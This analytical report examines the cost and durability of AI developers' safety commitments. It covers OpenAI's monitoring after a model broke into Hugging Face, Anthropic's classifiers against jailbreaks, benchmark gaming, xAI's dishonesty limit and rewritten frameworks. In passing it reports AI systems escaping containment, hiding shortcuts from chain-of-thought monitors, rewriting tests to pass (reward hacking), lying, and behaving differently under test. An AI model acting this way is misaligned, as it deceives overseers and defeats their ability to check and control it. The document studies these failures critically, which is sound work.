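OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before that break-in. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting such behavior. The June alert also shows that paging someone doesn't guarantee they will stop the work. The new 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default when staff are unsure.

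OpenAI's monitoring seems never to have covered these evaluations, so this was more a gap in coverage than the erosion of a safeguard. There is no evidence that OpenAI once monitored them and then stopped to save money. OpenAI attributes the gap to misjudgement. Cost may still have played a part, because a company that could afford to monitor everything wouldn't have to decide which work is risky enough to monitor.

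### Making safeguards cheaper

Engineers can also reduce a safeguard's cost without weakening it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters trained using a written list of what a model may and may not discuss. They are meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its filters added 23.7% to the cost of inference. The researchers had already lowered the cost by switching to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to build the filters. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

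*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs much less computation. A *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, checks every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go to a full classifier.

| | First version (2025) | Next version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% of the model's inference compute | 3.5% of the previous system's compute |
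| Effect on ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% of requests refused |

The two compute figures have different baselines. If the previous system still added 23.7% to inference compute, the new one would add about 0.8%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on inference would then pay about $8 million for the safeguard instead of $237 million.

Most of the saving comes from using the expensive classifier less often. The total overhead is

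cost of the probe + share of exchanges passed on × cost of the full classifier

Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the cost of inference, the full classifier would add 24% if it checked every exchange, and the probe sends 3% of exchanges to the classifier. The total added cost is 0.1% + 0.03 × 24%, or 0.82%. Sending only 1% would reduce this to 0.34%, but the probe might then miss more attacks. A lower overhead can therefore come from better engineering or a weaker safeguard, and outsiders can't tell which without a measure of how well the safeguard stops attacks.

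Anthropic's researchers published such a measure. Their new system made the filters cheaper without weakening them. Testers who attacked it found about one serious weakness per 200,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any version in the paper.

The lower refusal rate is especially valuable for AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.38% of steps at random, an agent would have a 53% chance of being interrupted at least once in 200 steps. At 0.05%, the chance would be about 10%. Real refusals cluster around certain subjects, so most customers would see fewer interruptions and security researchers would see many more.

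OpenAI may not be able to reduce the cost of its monitoring as much. Its system already uses cheap probes to select what to examine more closely, and it still costs about 20%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a person responds. The monitors have to follow an agent through long tasks and determine whether each action was authorized, which is harder than recognising a forbidden subject.

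### Do the cheap safeguards survive?

The keep-or-drop condition predicts that developers will keep safeguards that take little money, speed or capability and cut those that take more. Two examples fit this prediction. Anthropic made its classifiers cheap and kept using them, while OpenAI shortened the testing that delayed its releases.

No leading developer is known to have announced that it dropped a cheap filter. This is only weak evidence that cheap filters last, since a company could remove one without telling anyone. The closest public example is from April 2025, when OpenAI stopped assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on watching for violations after release. OpenAI didn't publish the test's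 cost, but the test probably used far less than 20% of compute. The company replaced a check on the model with a rule for its users, so even a fairly cheap safeguard can disappear if the developer no longer thinks the risk justifies it.

The 20% monitoring is a clearer exception to the prediction. No law required it, and OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, wasn't slowing down. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

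One explanation is that the break-out made monitoring more valuable to OpenAI. The direct cost of the incident was too small to explain the decision. Experts told Forlini that the investigation probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. If monitoring cost $600 million a year, as in the example above, it would have to prevent at least 40 such investigations a year to pay for itself. The research delays and the damage to OpenAI's reputation, shortly before a planned stock market listing, probably cost much more. OpenAI also feared a worse incident, since it called this one a "warning shot" about losing control of its models.

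OpenAI's own safety framework was another reason for the monitoring. On August 7, the company found that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, and it responded with stricter controls and more monitoring, as it explained at the time. That day it extended mandatory monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said the new measures were part of a wider tightening, not only a reaction to the breach. A voluntary rule that OpenAI was already rewriting therefore helped bring in one of the most expensive technical safeguards any developer has described.

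In September, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools, which it said came "with significant compute cost". It still described the internal system as current at the end of October, but the requirement was then less than three months old. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

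Better-behaved models could also make monitoring harder to justify. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. If total monitoring costs stay the same, each flag costs about twice as much. OpenAI's goal is for future models to behave so well that they never trigger the monitors, and a manager watching the budget could then reasonably ask why the company still spends 20% on them.

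## Passing safety tests without being safer

A developer can run every safety test it promised and still release a model that is no safer, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road. *Benchmark gaming* means raising a safety test score, deliberately or by accident, without a matching gain in safety.

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A safety test might use 1,000 questions to represent all the situations a model will meet in use. If the score has no consequences for the developer, a model that does well on the questions will probably do well elsewhere. But if the model can't be released without a good score, the developer has a reason to improve the answers to those questions alone, which is usually cheaper than making the whole model safer.

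A developer can pass a safety test without making its model safer or reporting a false number. It can report only the tests its model does well on, train the model on material that resembles the test, try several versions and publish the best, or choose a pass mark that its product already meets. A rule that depends on such a test puts very little burden on the company, so the company can keep the rule for years.

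### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

More capable models do better on some safety tests, so scores on those tests rise even if the developer does no safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, using the weighted combination of results on 12 knowledge and reasoning tests that differed most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, zero means there is no relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. On every safety test, a higher score counts as safer.

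| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
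| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks that get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biology | Lacks knowledge close to weapons work | −87.5% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four safety tests in the table were no more distinct from capability than capability tests typically are from each other. About half of the safety tests in the study had this problem. The bottom rows show that greater capability does not always make models safer, since the more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help with weapons.

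The scoring formula alone can turn a safety test into a capability test. *Calibration* means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence gets a better score of 0.05. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

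A test with a high correlation can still be useful. If stronger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues object to calling this progress in safety, and they advise researchers to concentrate on problems that more capability won't solve. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

Some practices have changed since 2024. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses the better measure of calibration. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues published MASK, a test meant to separate honesty from accuracy. Testers ask a model a question in a neutral setting to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The model counts as lying only if it contradicts its own belief, so a model that was wrong about everything could still get a perfect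 score for honesty.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Even a well-designed test can mislead if a company takes it many times and publishes only one result. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, producing a ranking from millions of votes. Researchers have used it to measure alignment with human preferences, though it isn't mainly a safety test. Ren and colleagues found a 62.1% correlation between its scores and capability.

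*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

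Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result because each score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other companies' models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the better of two identical copies would on average score about 6 points too high, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

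Companies usually test versions that differ from each other, so they can gain more than they would by testing identical ones. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing a better model is a good reason to test several. The researchers also simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another, which conflict. They could not see the private scores, so nobody outside Meta knows how much the company gained from its 27 attempts. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller competitor on the same ranking, and have an interest in the result.

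They also measured the effect of training a model on material similar to the test. As they raised the share of Arena conversations in its training data from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

Selection could get a model past a safety limit in the same way. Suppose a rule bars any model that lies on at least half of 1,000 questions, and a developer has five similar candidates that each lie 51% of the time. If every answer is independent and has a 51% chance of being a lie, each candidate has about a 25% chance of lying on fewer than half the questions, and there is about a 77% chance that at least one of the five does.

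### xAI's 50% limit

xAI (2025) set a limit of this kind in the risk framework it published on August 20, 2025. Its criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. This limit was undemanding, since the company's main model, Grok 4, already met it. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which has the same date as the framework, reports a rate of 43%. xAI did not explain in the framework why it chose 50%.

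Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a new programming model, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released it anyway, saying that the model was meant for coding and that the company did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". xAI also suggested that its safety training was partly responsible for the high rate, because the training had taught the model to answer any request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

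The second explanation is plausible. A model that declines to answer a loaded question hasn't contradicted its beliefs, so teaching it to refuse less often gives it more chances to lie. The first explanation is weaker. xAI wrote in the same document that people could use the model for general chat, and for that reason it ran most of its usual tests, except those for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, points out that the limit applied to every deployment, whatever the model's purpose. Gallagher adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own than with one that only talks.

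A better defence of the release would be that MASK was the wrong test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another version of the post, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. If so, releasing the coding model may have added little danger. But a company that thinks its test is wrong can replace it before the next release, and xAI kept the limit when it updated the framework on December 30 (xAI, 2025).

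The company's later models all scored below 50%, but the test changed along the way:

| Model | Published | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 (with reasoning) | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | "Modified" MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

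Another model, Grok 4 Fast, scored 47%, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

Grok 4.1's 49% is too close to the limit to show whether the model's true rate was above or below it. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points under the coin-toss assumption. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that honesty training had reduced lying, although the rate was higher than Grok 4's. Both can be true if the model lied even more before that training, but xAI did not publish the earlier score.

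The scoring method also has a loophole, because xAI counts a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent when it answers neutrally. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 900 of 1,000 questions and lies on 490 of those, for a rate of 49% across all 1,000. If it became more erratic, with consistent beliefs on only 800, and lied on the same share of those, its rate would fall to about 44%, and it would pass by a wider margin without being more honest.

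The fall to 27% was larger than either effect. xAI thought it might be due to better instruction-following, since it instructs its models not to deceive. But the company also found that better instruction-following made Grok 4.20 more vulnerable to harmful instructions. When the auditors' instructions encouraged misuse, the model cooperated 32% of the time, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. Between the two models' reports, compliance with harmful tasks on a test of AI agents also rose from 14% to 30%, and the success rate of attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions rose from 5% to 33%. Neither test had a published limit. Changes in how xAI ran the tests may explain part of this, but the honesty score alone would have made the new model look much safer.

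The near-zero scores are even harder to compare with the old ones. By the time Grok 4.5 came out in July, the company had gone public and become SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It had also stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. This is reasonable, because an actor reading a false line isn't lying. But the company published no score for an older model on the new version of the test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop from 27% to 0.67% came from the model rather than the grading. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has the only comparison that uses the same test, and there the dishonesty rate nearly tripled but remained low.

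By then xAI had dropped the limit. Its framework that took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026) doesn't mention MASK or set a maximum rate of dishonesty. It requires risks to be "acceptable", as determined by an overall judgment of the evidence. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* calls the honesty score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

xAI needed no outside consent to weaken this limit. It broke the limit within a week, kept it in writing for at least four months and dropped it within about ten months. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company could be fined for breaking a precise limit, while a promise to use judgment is much harder to break. Any company subject to the law therefore has an incentive to avoid precise limits, though xAI has not said that this was its reason.

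### Training that hides the problem

Training can teach a model to score well without doing the task properly, even when nobody intends it to. Reinforcement learning encourages whatever earns a high score from a grader, which can include shortcuts. For example, a coding model might change the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. Developers try to catch this partly by reading the model's chain of thought.

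In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally penalized the model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not writing about it, so the penalty taught it to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

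This model would have seemed greatly improved to anyone who read only its reasoning. The accident also made it harder to find out whether the model had improved, since a monitor can't flag a plan the model never writes down. Google cited the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. This is only one training run, but the mechanism is simple enough that other developers should expect the same problem. OpenAI's internal monitors are less vulnerable to it because they check a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

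The same problem can arise when developers penalise bad behaviour directly. During training, xAI uses a language model to judge how serious an undesirable behaviour is, and lowers the reward accordingly. This discourages lying if the judge detects every lie. But if it detects only clumsy lies, the model being trained may learn to lie more skilfully, and would then score better on a test that relies on a similar judge.

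*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, examined a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it. This is normally difficult to detect because graders usually reward what users want, so a model that serves either will behave the same way. To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

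This matters for safety tests because they grade models too. A model that has learned to please graders may behave well in a test because it is being graded, a reason that no longer applies when it talks to a customer. The study doesn't show that released models do this, since the run included no safety training and the researchers planted the conflicting beliefs. But it suggests that more training of this kind can strengthen the habit, and developers have been doing more of it because it improves their products. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

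### Secret questions, outside testers and incident reports

Keeping test questions secret is the obvious way to prevent training on them, and there is evidence that it helps. Open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones, so public scores have probably overstated open models' performance. But secrecy is hard to maintain. Singh and colleagues note that a company that runs its Chatbot Arena model on its own servers can collect every question the model receives. A tester who sends secret questions to a closed model has the same problem, unless the developer agrees not to keep them or the tester writes new ones each time.

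Outsiders also can't check a secret test for mistakes. xAI tests refusals on a private set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. In November 2025 it disclosed that it had run only the English ones for its earlier reports. In all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered between 5% and 7% of the requests, while xAI had reported 0% for its coding model three months earlier. To its credit, xAI found and admitted the error itself, but nobody outside the company could have found it.

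Outside testers can reduce the developer's control over what gets published, but they are less independent if they need the developer's cooperation. Chatbot Arena was an outside tester, but its unpublished policy favored a few large companies. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20, but its report on the final model doesn't include their findings. People can also disagree about which model the tests covered, as in a dispute over Google's Deep Think that Gallagher describes.

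Gallagher also argues that auditing accomplishes little if companies write their own standards, because an auditor can only confirm that a company followed its own rules, even if they are weak. She compares this with financial accounting in the United States, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board. A similar outside body could have decided whether xAI's 50% limit was strict enough and whether a coding model was exempt.

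Some of Singh and colleagues' proposals for Chatbot Arena would also suit safety tests. They want the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to a fixed number of versions, such as three at a time. A safety regulator could require a developer to name its tests and pass marks before training ends and then publish the results for every candidate. This would stop a company from choosing the luckiest score or the most flattering test, but it would not help with a model that had learned to please graders.

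Companies may resist such rules because weak tests are useful to them. Yew and Judge argue that evaluations help companies steer regulators towards voluntary standards. If they are right, good scores help companies do this even when the tests measure very little.

Reports of actual incidents show what people really do with a model, and they cover far more cases than any test. A model that passes all 1,000 questions on a test could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar conversations. OpenAI's July 2026 break-out exposed a monitoring gap that the company's planning had missed.

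However, incident reports arrive after the harm, and a company can lower the count by looking less carefully. xAI says it watches public conversations with Grok on the social network X and responds to risks it sees there, but acknowledges that most AI use is private, which makes outside reporting less useful. If regulators punished companies for the number of incidents they reported, Goodhart's law would apply to the reports too. Rules that punish concealment more heavily than the incident would reduce this problem.

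Nobody appears to have measured how long a safety benchmark stays informative. Ren and colleagues give one example of a benchmark that stopped being informative about safety, a set of language problems called ANLI that its creators selected because they fooled the leading models of the time. ANLI may once have measured how well a model withstood trick questions. By 2024, its scores had an 81.5% correlation with capability, so it had become largely another test of general ability, and this could happen without anyone gaming it.

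xAI used MASK as its pass mark for less than a year, but that shows only how long one company's rule lasted. To measure how long a test stays useful, researchers would need to follow several generations of models and check whether those with better scores caused fewer problems after release. Developers publish the scores but rarely enough about the problems to allow this comparison.

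## How companies rewrite their own safety rules

xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty after about ten months. Anthropic's promise to pause, probably the best-known safety commitment any AI company has made, lasted almost three times as long. Anthropic published it on September 19, 2023, and withdrew it on February 24, 2026. Neither company needed an outsider's consent.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

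The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework and the template for many of the eleven that followed. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft for models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause that model's development and release.

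Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "a public commitment", Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. The company would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment had an exception from the start, though many people took it as unconditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 the company widened the exception in a footnote. If a rival reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could now lower its own while it pressed the US government to act.

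Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists other changes from October 2024 in its changelog. Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequency. It had previously promised stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own, but now promised to test such a model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was well short of the thresholds. Anthropic had a respectable reason for each of these changes, all of which gave it more discretion.

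Anthropic made its next notable revision in May 2025, eight days before it first switched on its ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model weights.

Even so, Anthropic (2026) credits the RSP with pushing it to develop the classifiers that block questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also put safeguards in place when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. These are good signs that the policy was still working in 2025, although they come from the company's own account.

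### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's main reason for ending its promise to pause was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it ended the promise before it ever had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

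Anthropic's other reasons concerned what the higher levels would have required. RAND, a research institute, has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged that no company could currently meet it. Anthropic thought some of its own future requirements might be just as impossible for one company to meet. It had hoped test results showing danger would persuade governments to act before those requirements applied, but the results were ambiguous and American politics had turned against regulation. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, because laboratory trials took so long that newer models came out before the trials finished.

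Anthropic says it considered defining its ASL-4 and ASL-5 safety levels so that they would be easy to meet. Its promise would have stayed in place but required little, and few outsiders could have objected because the company had never said what those levels meant.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave a further reason in a blog post that Williams and Freund summarise. Under the old policy, finding that a model had a dangerous capability could force Anthropic to buy very costly safeguards or stop work, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the threshold. This incentive can affect decisions even if nobody falsifies a result. When the evidence is ambiguous, staff can ask for another test or treat a borderline score as below the threshold.

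Anthropic can be more candid about danger when its findings don't force it to pause, but its candor also has less effect. The new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with the company's overall assessment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic could write in such a report that the risk to the world was unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that this would alarm people as much as a pause.

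The main changes were these:

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Do not train or release it | Explain the decision in a Risk Report |
| Security against state hackers | A requirement at a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | Special safety case once a model can replace a junior remote researcher | Published assessments and safety projects once a model can double the pace of progress |
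| Hacking | Under "active assessment" | No threshold |
| Models used only inside the company | No regular overall risk report | Risk Reports cover those that pose significant extra risk |

Some of these changes are additions, and Anthropic kept every protection it already had. It promised to maintain ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors did. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as recording all critical development work and having AI search the records for threats. But these goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model above a very high capability threshold and omits important information. Anthropic's executives, board or trustees decide whether both conditions apply.

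Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They hadn't expected Anthropic to keep its promise to pause, and they think it was better to drop the promise openly. Anthropic believed it would lose its influence if it paused. If it had kept the promise and later used the exception, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk it was adding.

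That is a fair defence of the company's honesty, but the critics' complaint is that for the two years before, Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding and benefited from a reputation as a company that would stop. Breaking such a promise would have caused a scandal and perhaps led regulators to step in. In the keep-or-drop condition, the promise gave Anthropic a large penalty, *F*. Deleting the promise removed most of that penalty and drew a few weeks' criticism. Williams and Freund also worry that companies which copied the original policy will copy the retreat and leave out the reports. They argue that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

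### The terms about rivals

Anthropic's new policy makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic clearly leads the race to a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

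These terms don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, which is the one it was worried about. The second commitment is especially fragile because it applies only if every such competitor meets the standard. If Anthropic had four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had.

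Anthropic has also changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strict requirements and could relax them if others were lax. It now begins with modest requirements and tightens them if others are strict or if it is far ahead. Both policies could in principle lead to the same safeguards, but Anthropic no longer needs a reason to do less, and it doesn't have to do more until it has evidence about its rivals.

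OpenAI had added its own competitor clause ten months earlier, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said, "we may adjust our requirements". According to the conditions quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

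The duty to admit the change is the best part of the clause, because outsiders would learn when the rule weakened. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the limit is low if the rival has almost none. If OpenAI scored 8 out of 10 on safeguards and a new competitor scored 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. If every company had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

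OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. It had an opportunity by the summer of 2026, because several Chinese developers had released models that were good at hacking and had safeguards that hardly worked. OpenAI tightened its own safeguards instead.

### Disputed readings and borrowed tests

A company can also weaken a rule without changing its wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for hacking under its framework. The Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. It said it had no firm evidence that this model could.

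OpenAI's reading may have been what its staff intended. But the company interpreted a rule it had written itself, and it chose the reading that favored it when the stricter one would have slowed it down. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. No comparable principle applies to voluntary frameworks, but California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so judges may eventually hear such arguments.

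The dispute over Google's Deep Think was about which model the tests covered. Deep Think is a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning before it answers, and Google relied on an evaluation of an older model instead of fully evaluating the new one. Reusing an evaluation saves time and is reasonable if the new system is hardly more capable. But extra reasoning is meant to make a model better at hard problems, including dangerous ones, so the old result could easily understate the risk. Google could still say it had evaluated the model family, though critics could object that this left the product on sale without a proper evaluation.

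Neither episode changed the text of the two frameworks, so there is no repeal date to record, and this kind of erosion is harder to count than Anthropic's.

### Military use

Companies have also reversed outright bans. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase and kept a narrower ban on developing weapons or harming people. It has since taken on work for the US Defense Department.

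Google's ban lasted longer, for more than six and a half years. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both exclusions in February 2025. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI as one reason for the new principles.

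A company that bans military work loses the revenue from the contracts it turns down. That loss grew as governments bought more AI. Google's ban cost it little beyond one contract in 2018, but much more by 2025.

Anthropic, however, kept two limits on military use under greater pressure than either company had faced. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that it permit all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by designating it a supply chain risk. The dispute peaked in the same week that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Keeping the military limits risked the loss of one large customer, while a long pause could have left Anthropic behind its competitors in everything it sold.

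### Scores for frameworks and promises

These cases come from a few well-known companies, and critics were looking for such cases. Three projects have scored companies more systematically, but none was designed to measure how long rules last.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks in 2025 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and assigns responsibility for risks. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Hardly any companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or at what level of capability they would pause. Most of the companies therefore had no pause rule precise enough for anyone to tell whether they had broken it.

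In its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute grades companies on what they do as well as what they write. Independent experts mark each company from A to F using public information and answers to a questionnaire. The winter 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. By the July 2026 edition, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had no published framework, so they had no such rule to weaken. The grades are hard to compare over time because the institute changes its indicators and companies between editions.

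The third project comes closest to measuring whether companies keep their commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing, security for model weights and research on social risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies against these commitments using public evidence. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%.

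Companies lost points whenever they had published no evidence, even if they had done the work, so the scores don't show that they broke 48% of their promises. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five averaged about 54%. Companies have better reasons to say little about security than about any other subject, so this result probably exaggerates the neglect. The scores are better evidence about accountability, because for roughly half of what the companies had promised, outsiders had no way to tell whether they had done it.

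None of these projects can show whether a given rule is getting weaker. To show that, someone would have to score each version of a framework against the same criteria. Anthropic's policy would be a good place to start, since its changelog records the differences between versions.

### The Astra pause

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can attack such targets in new ways when given only a general goal.

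*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios thought this might be the first such commitment by a leading company over hacking. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House. Karnofsky worried that a company in this position would find reasons to say its model lacked the capability. OpenAI instead acted on preliminary results and confirmed the rating on September 1.

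The rule explains only some of what OpenAI stopped that summer:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After its models broke into Hugging Face, paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
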